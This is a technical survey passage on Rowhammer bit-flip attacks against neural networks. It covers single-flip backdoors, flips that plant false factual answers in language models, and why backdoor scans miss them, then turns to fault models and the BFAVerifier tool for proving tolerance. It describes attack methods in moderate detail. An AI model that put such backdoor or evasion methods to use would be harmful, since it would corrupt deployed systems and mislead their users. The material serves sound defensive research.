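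These tests are the best evidence that an attacker can implant a backdoor through Rowhammer, but the usually quoted figure of ten flips is for the smallest network. The ImageNet network needed 1,475 flips, each on a different memory page, and lost seven percentage points of accuracy.

### Backdoors from a single flip

An attack that needs only one flip avoids the problem of matching several weak cells. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ProFlip*, had already reduced the number of flips to on the order of ten by choosing them progressively. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, then reduced it to one in networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. Their attack, OneFlip, reverses the order of Targeted Bit Trojan. It first selects a bit in a last-layer weight and then fits the trigger to that flip.

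In their illustration, flipping the lowest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.75 into 1.5. The unit that feeds this weight outputs 0.1 on a normal image and 10 on an image with the trigger. The flip adds only 0.075 to the target class's score on a normal image but 7.5 on a triggered one. Many weights in a large network barely affect its accuracy, so the attacker can look for one of these to flip.

A flip can have a much larger effect than in the illustration, where the trigger already adds 7.5 to the score in the intact network. Flipping a higher exponent bit, the one in place 3, multiplies a weight by 256, so a weight of about 0.006 becomes 1.5. The same trigger then adds 0.06 to the score before the flip and 15 after it.

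Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs, with several network designs. On average, 99.6% of triggered images went to the target class, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SoleFlip, a similar attack that uses one flip to implant a backdoor in quantized networks, whose weights are small integers.

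Choosing the flip first probably also suits the hardware, because an attacker with a list of weak memory cells can look for any suitable weight that has a bit stored in one of them and then build the trigger around it. To use the trigger in practice, the attacker still has to get it in front of the camera or into the uploaded file.

### Steering a language model's answers

The researchers who ruined language models with single flips have since tried to control what the models answer. In *TFL*, they picked false answers to two questions: who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the highest. The loss L_attack is the average of −log p over only the words of the false answer in the reply, where p is the probability that the model gives to each word.

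In each round, the search lists the 100 flips that score highest under the rule from the team's single-flip attack. It measures how much each flip lowers L_attack and how much it lowers the model's accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. It then keeps the flip with the best balance between the two and repeats, up to a limit of 50 flips.

The attack succeeded on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using 3 to 14 flips in the last layer. An 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B needed four flips, after which it scored 76% on a reading test, 81% on school mathematics and 48% on trivia questions.

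The team describes such side effects as minor, but this seems to understate the damage to factual knowledge. In the same comparison, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B still scored 68% on the trivia questions after a different attack flipped 50 bits. The intact model probably scores at least that well, so the four flips appear to have lowered its score by 20 points or more.

A plausible false answer is easier to implant than an unrelated one. In the 16-bit version of Qwen3-8B, one flip made the model name William Henry Harrison as the first U.S. president. Making it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese given name, took eight. Implanting unrelated answers to two questions took 32 flips, compared with 4 for plausible answers, and lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics to 60%.

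Limiting the side damage during the search also helped the attack. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the team measured this damage by how well the model predicts Wikipedia text instead of by MMLU, which takes more compute. Without this measurement, a search of every layer failed after 50 flips and left accuracy in mathematics at 4%. With it, the attack succeeded after nine flips and left accuracy at 62%. Flips chosen without it apparently damage the model so much that it can no longer produce even the chosen false answer.

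Two questions with short, well-known answers are a narrow test. Researchers have also reported that bit flips can weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Attackers who know only part of the model

All the attacks so far assume that the attacker has the exact weights. In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) attacked a model with a public encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a private decoder, which turns that representation into an answer. Programs on the same machine share the encoder through memory, but the attacker cannot inspect the decoder. Their attack, Groan, still implanted a highly effective backdoor and largely preserved the model's performance, even with memory protection in place. Keeping part of a model secret is therefore not a reliable defence if the rest is public.

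*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows only a language model's architecture. The attacker takes a public model of the same design and finds the layer where the spread of internal values changes most. Within that layer, the attacker looks for large weights that receive large inputs and tests flips of their leading bits. The search doesn't compute gradients, which roughly halves the memory it needs.

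This attack mainly targets accuracy and has no L_keep. Between 1 and 24 flips ruined four language models with 4-bit weights. The team found the flips using one public set of questions, and the same flips also ruined performance on other tests, so the attacker evidently doesn't need the victim's data. There is weaker evidence that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, because these tests varied the data much more than the weights. The vision-language models in the previous section are better evidence, because they inherited damaging bits from the language models they were built on.

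The paper also includes a targeted version, which requires test data. The stated goal is to push answers towards option C in a multiple-choice test, and the paper reports success rates of 90% to 100% after 2 to 10 flips in three 8-bit models. But Almalky and colleagues define success as the share of target-class questions that the model gets wrong. A model that always answered A would score 100%, so the figures don't establish that the attacker controlled the answers. The paper gives no accompanying measure of how well the models still worked.

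### What a backdoor scan and an accuracy test can miss

Owners can scan a network for backdoors before deploying it. Some scanners try to reconstruct a trigger, and others look for unusual patterns in the hidden units. These tools examine the stored model. As Rakin and colleagues point out in *TBT*, an attacker can wait until a clean model file has passed the scan, then add a backdoor by flipping bits in the running model.

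A later scan of the file won't find it either, because the copy on disk stays untouched, as it did with DeepHammer. Tol and colleagues note that once the program unloads the model, only the wrong answers remain as evidence. Li and colleagues describe one exception, in which the flip happens near the end of training and the computer saves it with the weights, so a scanner might find it.

*Deep-TROJ* (2024) describes a backdoor implanted by flipping bits in the page table. The flips make the network read a different block of memory in place of some of its weights. The original weights stay intact, so inspecting the memory that holds them would reveal no errors.

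Testing the running model's accuracy catches cruder attacks, such as the 84-flip backdoor or the hen example, because a loss of ten points is obvious. OneFlip's average loss of 0.06% is 6 images in 10,000. For a network with about 92% accuracy, chance alone shifts the result by around 0.3 points between samples of that size, so a test on fresh images could not reveal the attack. Rerunning the same images and comparing each answer with the original is more sensitive. But in the small network, inputs near (1, 1) without the trigger all get the same answers as before, so comparing them would not reveal the attack either.

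Scanning the running model for backdoors would help only if the owner repeated the scan, since a flip can happen at any time. Even repeated scans may miss the backdoor, because Li and colleagues report that OneFlip withstands existing backdoor defences. The owner can also compare the weights in memory with those in the stored file, either bit by bit or with a checksum. This doesn't require guessing the trigger, and it can expose a flip that leaves accuracy unchanged.

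The original property still holds for the small network with the backdoor, so proving it again for the running model would not reveal the backdoor. The proof would also have to cover inputs with the trigger. A proof made before deployment would have to cover the network after the flip too, which means deciding in advance which flips to allow for.

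## Fault models: which altered networks a guarantee must cover

A fault model is the set of altered networks that an analysis assumes faults can produce. A network is bit-flip tolerant for a property if the property holds for every altered network in the set. A proof of tolerance does not cover networks outside the set, even if an attacker can create them. But if the set includes networks that no fault can create, the proof may fail because of one of them, making a safe network look unsafe.

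### At most n flips in each of m parameters

Zhang and colleagues model an attacker who can alter at most m parameters (weights or biases) and flip at most n bits in each. An (m, n) attack vector lists the chosen parameters and the bits to flip in each. If m and n are both 0, the network cannot change and the problem is ordinary verification.

In one of the team's examples, which uses the small network with m = n = 2, two bits of the first weight flip, turning 1001 into 0011, and one bit of the second flips, turning 1101 into 1001. The weights change from −0.7 and −0.3 to 0.3 and −0.7. After these three flips, the first hidden sum at the input (1, 1) is −0.4, so the unit stays off and the network still predicts class 1.

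For a network with K parameters of Q bits each, the number of altered networks with exactly m altered parameters is

C(K, m) × (C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, n))^m

C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m parameters out of K, and the sum in brackets is the number of ways to flip between 1 and n bits of one parameter. The smallest digit classifier in the team's tests has about 8,280 parameters. With 8 bits per parameter, it has 66,240 possible single-bit flips and about 2.19 billion ways to flip one bit in each of two parameters. If checking one altered network took a second, checking all the single flips would take about 18 hours, and checking all the two-parameter flips would take nearly 70 years.

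Raising n, the number of bits flipped in a parameter, adds far fewer altered networks to check than raising m, the number of parameters attacked. An attacker who can flip up to four bits of a single parameter has 162 choices for each parameter, or about 1.34 million across the network. Zhang and colleagues tested n = 1, 2 and 4 but kept m at 1, arguing that flipping several bits with Rowhammer takes a long time and seldom works.

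The pair of flips that progressive bit search missed in the small network shows that a proof for m = 1 doesn't extend to m = 2.

### A limit on the total number of flips

The attacks in earlier sections are mostly measured by how many bits they flip, regardless of how many parameters those bits belong to. Yan and colleagues write the whole model as one string of bits, ω, and the model after a flip of bit i as ω ⊕ δᵢ, where δᵢ is a string with a single 1 in place i. With a limit of k flips, the fault model contains every ω ⊕ δ in which δ has at most k ones.

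For the digit classifier, there are 2,193,835,680 ways to flip exactly two bits. In 231,840 of these, both flips are in the same parameter, so a proof for (2, 1), which allows only one flip per parameter, misses them. A proof for (2, 2) includes them, but it also has to cover attacks with three or four flips, which raises the number of networks with two altered parameters from about 2.2 billion to about 44 billion.

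### An interval around every weight

A weight-perturbation certificate covers every network that can be made by changing any or all of the weights, each by up to a fixed distance. This infinite set suits small changes better than large ones. To include a sign-bit flip in any 8-bit weight, the interval must extend 128 steps either way. No weight in the symmetric scheme is larger than 127 steps, so the set then includes a network whose weights are all zero. That network gives every input the same scores, so hardly any useful property can hold for every network in the set.

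An interval of one step either way covers a flip in the lowest bit of every weight, even if all of them flip together. But it also contains networks that such flips can't produce. In the small network, for example, the eight weights have 256 combinations of lowest-bit flips, counting the one with no flips. In all of them, class 1 still scores higher when both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The property fails within the one-step interval, though, because the second output becomes higher when the weight from the second hidden unit to the first output moves from 0 to −1 step and the weight from the same unit to the second output moves from −1 step to 0.

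Those two changes barely alter the value, but each would take four bit flips, because 0 is 0000 and −1 is 1111 in two's complement. An interval measures the distance between values, whereas an attacker's effort depends on the number of bits that differ.

Values that no bit flip can produce matter less when only one weight varies. A single flip turns the stored 4-bit integer −1 into 7, −5, −3 or −2, and the interval from −5 to 7 contains eight integers besides −1 that a single flip can't produce. In a network with one hidden layer, moving one weight in a given direction shifts the gap between two scores in only one direction, if at all. So if both ends of the interval are safe, everything between them is too, but this isn't guaranteed in deeper networks.

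### Independent random flips

Analysts often model accidental errors by letting each bit flip independently with the same probability p, as Bacellar and colleagues did in their comparison of number formats. Any combination of flips is then possible, so analysts can usually prove only that a property holds with a stated probability.

A proof for single flips can supply that probability. If p is one in a million, the digit classifier's 66,240 bits have about a 0.2% chance of two or more flips. If the classifier has the property when intact and keeps it after any one flip, the property therefore holds with a probability of at least about 99.8%. In a model with a billion 8-bit parameters, the same rate would cause 8,000 flips on average, so a proof for one flip would be almost useless.

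Showing that a network tolerates random bit flips does not show that it tolerates flips chosen by an attacker. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. After 300 random flips, the robot succeeded almost as often as before, but on the longest tasks a single chosen flip made its success rate collapse. The 300-flip result is presumably for quantized weights, because ten or more random flips in the BF16 version produced invalid numbers.

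Real accidents aren't always independent either. The electromagnetic pulses described earlier changed millions of bits at the same addresses day after day. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) distinguishes deliberate flips from random hardware faults and describes permanent "stuck-at" faults, which fix a weight at zero or one and remain after the model is reloaded. These faults are common in memristive hardware, which stores values as electrical resistance.

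The table compares the fault models for the digit classifier with 8,280 parameters of 8 bits.

| Fault model | Altered networks | Main omission | Main excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): one flip in one parameter | 66,240 | attacks that need several flips | flips that the memory doesn't allow |
| (2, 1): one flip in each of two parameters | about 2.19 billion | two flips in one parameter | pairs that the memory doesn't allow |
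| two flips in total | about 2.19 billion | attacks that need more flips | pairs that the memory doesn't allow |
| interval of one step around every weight | infinitely many | every flip above the lowest bit | values that no small number of flips can produce |
| independent flips with probability p | every possible bit string | an attacker's choice of bits | none, but the guarantee is only a probability |

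### One stored number with many uses

These definitions work best when each stored number is one weight with one use, but often it isn't. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and uses the same weights at every position. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a 2-by-2 filter fits in four positions on a 3-by-3 grid. If this is written as an ordinary layer, with a separate entry for every connection, each filter weight appears four times.

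Flipping one bit of the shared weight changes all four entries in the same way. A fault model that allows only one entry to change would exclude this fault. Allowing four independent changes would include it, but with 8-bit weights there are 4,096 ways to flip one bit in each of four entries, and only eight of them can result from a flip in the stored weight. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by counting stored parameters, so the shared weight still has m = 1.

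This works for flips that last through a whole inference. A brief fault while the processor reads the weight could affect only one of its four uses, so the copies could differ.

A bit flip in a step size, also called a scale factor, is a larger problem because it can change many weights at once. In the small network, flipping the sign bit of the output step size changes it from 1/7 to −1/7 and reverses the sign of all four output weights. The outputs at (1, 1) become (0, 1/7), so the network predicts class 2, even though every stored integer is still correct. In a layer with a million weights, the same flip would change every nonzero weight, which is more than any practical value of m would allow.

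Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* to implant backdoors in quantized vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same kind of layers as language models. With 50 flips, all five designs tested assigned more than 90% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class. Earlier attacks typically stayed below 80%. The new attack matched or exceeded the best of them with between a twentieth and an eighth as many flips. It kept its flips at least 4 kilobytes apart, so no two fell in the same memory page.

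An interval model covers only the mildest changes to a step size. In a layer with 8-bit weights and a 32-bit floating-point step size, an interval of one step around each weight covers a flip in any of the lowest 17 mantissa bits of the step size, because such a flip changes the weights by less than 1%. A flip in the sign or exponent moves the weights far outside the interval. It is better to list the step size as a separate parameter with its own number format.

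A fault model also needs a separate format for biases. Zhang and colleagues give biases the same number of bits as the weights, but integer-only software commonly stores 8-bit weights with 32-bit biases. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) measured the average squared change in the output scores of six convolutional networks after a random flip. The change was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a typical group of biases than for a typical group of 8-bit weights. The 8-bit groups hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the bits, so random flips rarely reveal this weakness.

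The same team's attack, CoarseHammer, flips any bits it can in these small high-precision groups, without knowing the model's weights. In simulations where every flip landed in its target group, it reduced each of ten models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. Successful runs needed a median of at most 24 flips. When the team carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a real machine, the median attack cut four language models' accuracy on a multiple-choice exam to the 25% expected from guessing, and ResNet50's accuracy on small images from 96% to 21%.

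Covering such biases need not add many single flips. The digit classifier has 40 biases, and storing them in 32 bits instead of 8 would add 960 single flips to the original 66,240. But the larger changes in bias values would make the proof harder and might reveal that the network isn't tolerant.

### What real memory allows

All four fault models treat every bit as equally easy to flip. In DRAM, however, an attacker depends on weak cells, most of which flip in only one direction. Of the small network's 32 weight bits, 18 are 1s and 14 are 0s, so if the memory's cells only flip from 1 to 0, 14 of the 32 single-bit flips are impossible.

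Weak cells also limit which flips can occur together. Tol and colleagues found that an attacker can usually match a weak cell to one chosen bit in a memory page, but seldom to two. All the bits of an 8-bit weight normally lie in the same page, so the (1, 2) model, which allows any two flips in one weight, gives the attacker more power than they would usually have.

Setting m to 1 restricts the attacker too much, since the Rowhammer attacks in earlier sections altered several weights at once. A model with n = 1 and a larger m would match Rowhammer better than one with m = 1 and a larger n, but checking it would take far more computation because of the number of combinations.

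The scarcity of flippable memory cells protects individual bits much better than it protects the network. Abumandour and colleagues cite a median of 33 flippable bits per million across 40 DDR4 modules. For a module with only 0.01 per million, they calculate that an attacker who has searched a gigabyte has a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one specific bit. If flipping any bit in the high-precision groups is enough, the chance is between 94.8% and almost 100%.

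Error-correcting code (ECC) memory also changes which altered networks a guarantee must cover. ECC repairs a single flip, so the (1, 1) model includes 66,240 networks that a working ECC system would prevent. But three flips in one word can get past ECC, and a 16-byte word holds sixteen 8-bit weights. A fault model for that memory would need to include clusters of at least three flips across neighbouring weights, plus the extra bit that ECC may flip by mistake.

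For a model that will run on many machines, a guarantee is safer if it allows any bit to flip in either direction, though this will cause some false alarms. If the defender excluded flips that can't occur in a particular memory module, the guarantee would apply only to that module, and only if the defender had found all its weak cells.

### Faults that leave every weight intact

During inference, a processor uses activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, as well as weights and biases. Zhang and colleagues mention that attackers can change activations, but their guarantee covers only weights and biases.

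In the small network, the first hidden unit outputs 0 at (1, 1). As a 32-bit floating-point number, 0 consists entirely of 0 bits, and flipping its leading exponent bit turns it into 2. The network's outputs then become (−2, 11/7), so it predicts class 2. No single bit flip in the unit's incoming weights can make its output nonzero at this input. The digit classifier has 30 hidden units, so if each unit's output is a 32-bit number, there are only 960 possible single-bit flips in these outputs. A fault model could include them, but it would also need to specify when they happen, because the processor computes new activations for every input.

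A fault can also change the program that does the calculations. If it made the small network's output layer stop after the first term of each sum, both outputs would be 0 at (1, 1). Class 1 would then no longer score higher, even though every weight and activation was correct.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, caused a fault of this general kind with Rowhammer. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can rely on the same shared library for matrix arithmetic. One flip in that library's code made the program take the wrong branch and reduced the accuracy of four kinds of image classifier to chance. The attacker didn't need to know the network's weights or design, and the same vulnerable bits worked almost equally well against different models. The attack required the victim to load the library as a separate shared file, so a program with its own built-in copy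 would not be vulnerable in the same way.

Bit flips in a network's compiled code can also damage it. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied 16 networks that compilers had turned into machine code that included the network's structure, and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in each. Attacks on real DDR4 memory needed an average of 1.4 flips to reduce a classifier to random guessing, and 71.1% succeeded with one flip. The attacker knew the network's structure but not its weights. Many vulnerable bits were the same in programs with the same structure and different weights, so the attacker could look for them in programs built with other weights. About 70% of the bits chosen this way worked, compared with 2% for a basic search.

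Quantization didn't help, because it limits how far a weight can move and these flips don't change the weights. For the same reason, raising m and n can't make the fault model cover either attack. An altered instruction may skip a layer, repeat a calculation or crash the program, and the result may not correspond to any setting of the network's weights. A proof about altered weights therefore has to assume that the code is intact.

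## Proving that no permitted bit flip breaks a property

Once an analyst has chosen a fault model, a verifier can try to prove that a property holds for every altered network the fault model allows. Zhang and colleagues published such a verifier, BFAVerifier, in April 2025 and describe it as the first for bit-flip attacks. It works on quantized networks and assumes that the attacker alters only one parameter. A fast approximate analysis shows that altering most of the parameters cannot break the property, and a slow exact solver checks the rest.

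### The definition, checked by hand

Let N be a network, φ the precondition on its input and ψ the postcondition on its output. An (m, n) attack vector ρ, which alters at most m parameters by at most n bits each, turns N into N^ρ. The network is bit-flip tolerant for the property if

φ(x) implies ψ(N^ρ(x)), for every input x and every permitted ρ

There are finitely many attack vectors, so running every altered network once settles the question for a single input, but there are usually infinitely many inputs. With m and n both 1, the small network from the earlier sections has 32 altered versions. At the input (1, 1), the unaltered network's scores are 0 and −1/7, so class 1 leads by 1/7, or about 0.143. The table shows what each flip does to the stored integer, starting with the sign bit, and the lead that remains after the worst of the four flips.

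| Weight | Stored integer | After each single flip | Smallest lead of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | −7 | 1, −3, −5, −8 | 0.143 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | −3 | 5, −7, −1, −4 | 0.143 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | 3 | −5, 7, 1, 2 | 0.029 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 7 | −1, 3, 5, 6 | 0.029 |
| Hidden 1 to output 1 | −7 | 1, −3, −5, −8 | 0.143 |
| Hidden 2 to output 1 | 0 | −8, 4, 2, 1 | −1 |
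| Hidden 1 to output 2 | 6 | −2, 2, 4, 7 | 0.143 |
| Hidden 2 to output 2 | −1 | 7, −5, −3, −2 | −1 |

Only two flips change the class, and each reverses the sign of one of the second hidden unit's two outgoing weights. One makes the scores −8/7 and −1/7, and the other makes them 0 and 1, so class 2 leads by 1 in both cases.

Sign flips elsewhere don't change the predicted class. If the weight from input 2 to the second hidden unit goes from 7 to −1, its value falls from 0.7 to −0.1. The unit's sum is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, the second score is −0.2/7, and class 1 still wins by 0.029. If the weight from input 2 to the first hidden unit goes from −3 to 5, that unit's sum rises from −1 to −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2. ReLU still returns 0, so neither score changes.

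The network is therefore not tolerant of single flips at (1, 1), but it would be if those two sign bits could not flip. The other 30 flips are harmless for every pair of inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, because none of them raises the first hidden sum above −0.08 or lowers the second below 0.08.

### One interval in place of many flips

The obvious way to prove tolerance over a region of inputs is to build each altered network and give it to an ordinary verifier. An 8-bit parameter needs 8 such checks if one bit may flip and 162 if up to four may. BFAVerifier checks many flips at once, in five steps:

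1. Take one parameter and work out which values up to n flips can give it.
2. Cover the negative values with one interval and the others with a second.
3. For each interval, compute bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every weight in the interval and every input in the region.
4. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, cut the interval in half and try again, if necessary until only single values are left.
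5. Collect the parameters with any interval still unproved and pass them to an exact solver.

In the small network, the weight from input 1 to the second hidden unit has the stored integer 3. Flips can make it −5, 1, 2 or 7, so the two intervals are −5 on its own and 1 to 7. For the interval from 1 to 7, the weight's value lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Over the square, the hidden sum then lies between 0.72 and 1.54, and the second score lies between −0.22 and −0.10. The first score is 0, so the network predicts class 1. For −5, the hidden sum lies between 0.08 and 0.32, and the network again predicts class 1. These two calculations cover all four flips for every input in the square.

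The interval from 1 to 7 also contains 4, 5 and 6, which no single flip can produce. They don't make the proof fail here, but such a value could in a deeper network, and step 4 would then remove it.

### Linear bounds when a weight can vary

Simple interval arithmetic failed earlier on the difference between two units that both compute ReLU(x), because it treats them as independent. DeepPoly, an existing verification method, handles such cases better because it stores not only numeric bounds for each unit but also lower and upper bounds that are linear in the previous layer's values. It substitutes these linear bounds backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. For x between 0 and 1, both units in the example equal x, so the difference becomes x − x, which is 0.

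ReLU causes trouble when its input z can be either negative or positive. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, DeepPoly encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is

u(z − l) / (u − l)

and meets the graph at both ends. The lower line is either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.

DeepPoly assumes that all the weights are fixed. Zhang and colleagues extended it to a method called SymPoly, in which one weight w can be anywhere between two limits. SymPoly puts bounds directly on the product w × ReLU(z):

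| Range of w | Lower bound on the product | Upper bound on the product |
|---|---|---|
| zero or positive | lowest w × lower line | highest w × upper line |
| zero or negative | lowest w × upper line | highest w × lower line |
| both signs | lowest w × upper line | highest w × upper line |

Bounding ReLU(z) first and then multiplying by w would also be sound, but looser. Suppose z lies between −1 and 3 and w between 1 and 2. The lower bound on ReLU(z) is then the line z, which is −1 at z = −1, and multiplying by a weight of up to 2 lowers it to −2. Because ReLU is never negative, SymPoly can instead use the fact that the product is at least 1 × ReLU(z), which is at least z. This gives a bound of −1 at z = −1, which is still below the true value of 0 but half as far off.

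A weight in the first layer multiplies an input that may be negative, so SymPoly uses a different pair of lines there. Splitting the weight's range at zero makes these bounds tighter. If the weight and the input can each be anything from −1 to 1, the bounds on their product are −1 and 1 whatever the input is. After the split, each half gives bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 when the input is 0. The split also excludes values that bit flips cannot produce. For a stored −1, the interval from −5 to −1 and the single value 7 cover every possible result, so the values between −1 and 7 are left out.

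An altered bias is the easiest case because it only adds a constant to the unit's sum. SymPoly adds the smallest possible bias to the lower bound and the largest to the upper bound, and this step loses no precision.

In the small network, the approximate analysis clears six of the eight weights over the square. For the weight from the second hidden unit to output 1, it clears the interval from 0 to 4 but not −8. For the weight from the same unit to output 2, it clears −5 to −1 but not 7. The single values −8 and 7 cannot be split further, so both weights go to the exact solver.

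### The exact solver

An unproved parameter may still be safe, because the bounds may be too loose. To find out, BFAVerifier writes the remaining question as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. A solver either finds values that satisfy the constraints or proves that none exist.

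Each permitted alteration gets its own binary variable. For the two remaining weights in the small network, measured in steps, the constraints are

w₁ = 0 − 8δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄

w₂ = −1 + 8δ₅ − 4δ₆ − 2δ₇ − δ₈

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₈ = 1

Exactly one δ must be 1, which selects one flip in one weight. For example, setting δ₅ to 1 changes w₂ from −1 to 7. If several bits may flip, each combination of flips has its own variable.

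Further constraints keep the input inside the region and reproduce the network's arithmetic, with a binary variable for each ReLU that could be on or off. The altered weight multiplies a value that also varies, but this product can be written exactly in linear form because it reduces to binary variables times bounded numbers. The last constraints require a wrong class to have the highest score. Any solution therefore specifies a complete attack, with a parameter, the bits to flip and an input that the altered network misclassifies. For the small network, one solution is δ₅ = 1 with the input (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the tool to find critical bits in this way.

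These constraints require exactly one δ to equal 1, so they exclude the intact network, which the definition of tolerance includes. The team therefore tested only regions where the intact network already had the property.

### Soundness, completeness and worst-case difficulty

If the approximate analysis proves a parameter safe, the result is reliable because the intervals contain every value the flips can produce and the linear bounds contain every output that can result. The exact program needs no approximation because a binary variable can describe the two straight pieces of ReLU exactly and the program lists the flips one by one. BFAVerifier is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

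This result concerns exact arithmetic. The team set the approximate analysis to allow for rounding errors, but the exact step used Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in floating point and accepts very small violations of constraints. An individual answer is therefore open to slight doubt when two scores almost tie.

Sigmoid and tanh are curves that a linear program can only approximate, so the team ran only the approximate analysis on networks that use them. That analysis can prove that a network tolerates the permitted bit flips, but it cannot prove that a network doesn't. The method also assumes that only the weights and biases are integers and that the network computes in floating point. Chips that also round the values passed between layers would need a different encoding.

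Zhang and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a permitted bit flip can break a property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is quick, because it only requires running the altered network on the proposed input. Finding one is at least as hard as finding an input that breaks a property of an unaltered network, a problem already known to be NP-complete. In the worst case, every known exact method for such problems takes time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

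The proof turns an ordinary verification problem into a tolerance problem. It places several copies of a network side by side, gives them all the same input and requires only that at least one copy's output satisfies the postcondition. An altered parameter can damage only one copy. If there are more copies than the attacker can alter parameters, at least one copy still behaves like the original, so the combined network is tolerant exactly when the original has the property. (The paper specifies n + 1 copies, but the argument needs m + 1, since n counts the bits within a parameter.)

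Allowing bit flips therefore adds many cases to verification but doesn't move it into a harder complexity class. With one altered parameter, the approximate analysis runs in time polynomial in the size of the network. The exact step is still NP-complete with one altered parameter, so BFAVerifier is designed to leave as few parameters as possible for that step.

### How much time the intervals save

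The team compared the intervals with running DeepPoly on each flip separately. It used 28 classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They had 30 to 5,120 hidden units and stored their parameters in 4 or 8 bits. For each network, the team took 20 images and let every pixel change by at most 0, 2 or 4, presumably in grey levels out of 255. The attacker could flip up to 1, 2 or 4 bits in one parameter. Because the largest networks have millions of parameters, the team sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases in each layer. The table gives the total time in GPU hours.

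| Bits per parameter | Each flip separately | Intervals | Intervals without halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.9 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 488.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 |

The smaller number of checks explains most of this speedup. An 8-bit parameter has 8 + 36 + 162 = 206 altered versions across the three limits on flips. Checking two intervals for each limit instead takes 6 checks, about 34 times fewer, and the measured time fell by a factor of 33. For a 4-bit parameter, the number of checks falls from 29 to 6, a factor of 4.8, and the measured time fell by a factor of 5.1. The benefit therefore grows with the number of flips the fault model allows in one parameter.

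Using intervals did not reduce precision in these tests. Rounded to two decimal places, the intervals missed 0.00% of the parameters that the separate checks proved safe, and in some settings they proved up to 0.11% more. Without the halving in step 4, the analysis missed up to 0.59% of the parameters that the separate checks proved safe. Halving added only about 5% to the running time.

The intervals left between 0.97% and 4.85% of parameters unproved. The share was higher at 4 bits than at 8 in all nine combinations of pixel change and flip limit. This seems to conflict with the paper's observation, based on fewer networks, that lower precision tends to make a network more robust. An unproved parameter isn't necessarily vulnerable, so these results don't refute the observation, but they don't support choosing 4 bits over 8.

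### Aircraft networks: mostly counterexamples

A network with 99% of its parameters proven safe is still not tolerant of bit flips, because an attack needs only one vulnerable parameter. The whole-network tests used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 neural networks each have six hidden layers of 50 units and score five possible instructions, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict".

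DeepPoly could prove few of the standard safety properties for the original networks even without faults, so the team used retrained versions with an average accuracy of 86.6%. After quantizing these to 8 bits, the team found 55 network-property pairs for which DeepPoly could prove the property without faults. Checking each pair with limits of 1, 2 and 4 flips in any one parameter gave 165 tasks, each with a one-hour time limit.

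| Situation and required instruction | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: weak left | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: weak right | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: strong left | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: strong right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Intruder near, coming from the left: strong right | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
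| Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

Thirteen of the 14 proofs are for the case where the other aircraft is far away. When it is close or straight ahead, the networks almost always failed. The first five rows cover 41 pairs of a network and a property, and in at least 38 of them, all three tasks ended in a counterexample, including the task that allowed only one flipped bit. So for nearly all of these pairs, an attacker who can flip the right bit can make the network give the wrong instruction in some situation the property covers. The results don't measure how common such situations are.

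The approximate analysis had nevertheless cleared an average of 98.0% to 99.9% of the parameters, depending on the property. Most of the rest were in the early layers. In the small digit classifiers described next, most of the uncleared parameters were in the middle layers, so there seems to be no general rule about where a network is weakest.

Halving the intervals mattered more here than in the sampled comparison. Without it, the approximate analysis proved 9 tasks instead of 11, and 25 tasks timed out instead of 18.

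### Digit classifiers: size helps, with an exception

The team ran 2,160 tasks on twelve small digit classifiers and reported detailed results for one setting, 8-bit networks with single flips and fixed images. Each row of the table covers 20 images.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Accuracy | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 units | 8,280 | 92.8% | 0 | 20 |
| 3 of 30 units | 26,620 | 96.4% | 11 | 9 |
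| 3 of 50 units | 47,360 | 96.4% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 units | 8,500 | 92.9% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 of 30 units | 28,480 | 97.0% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 of 50 units | 52,460 | 97.2% | 0 | 20 |

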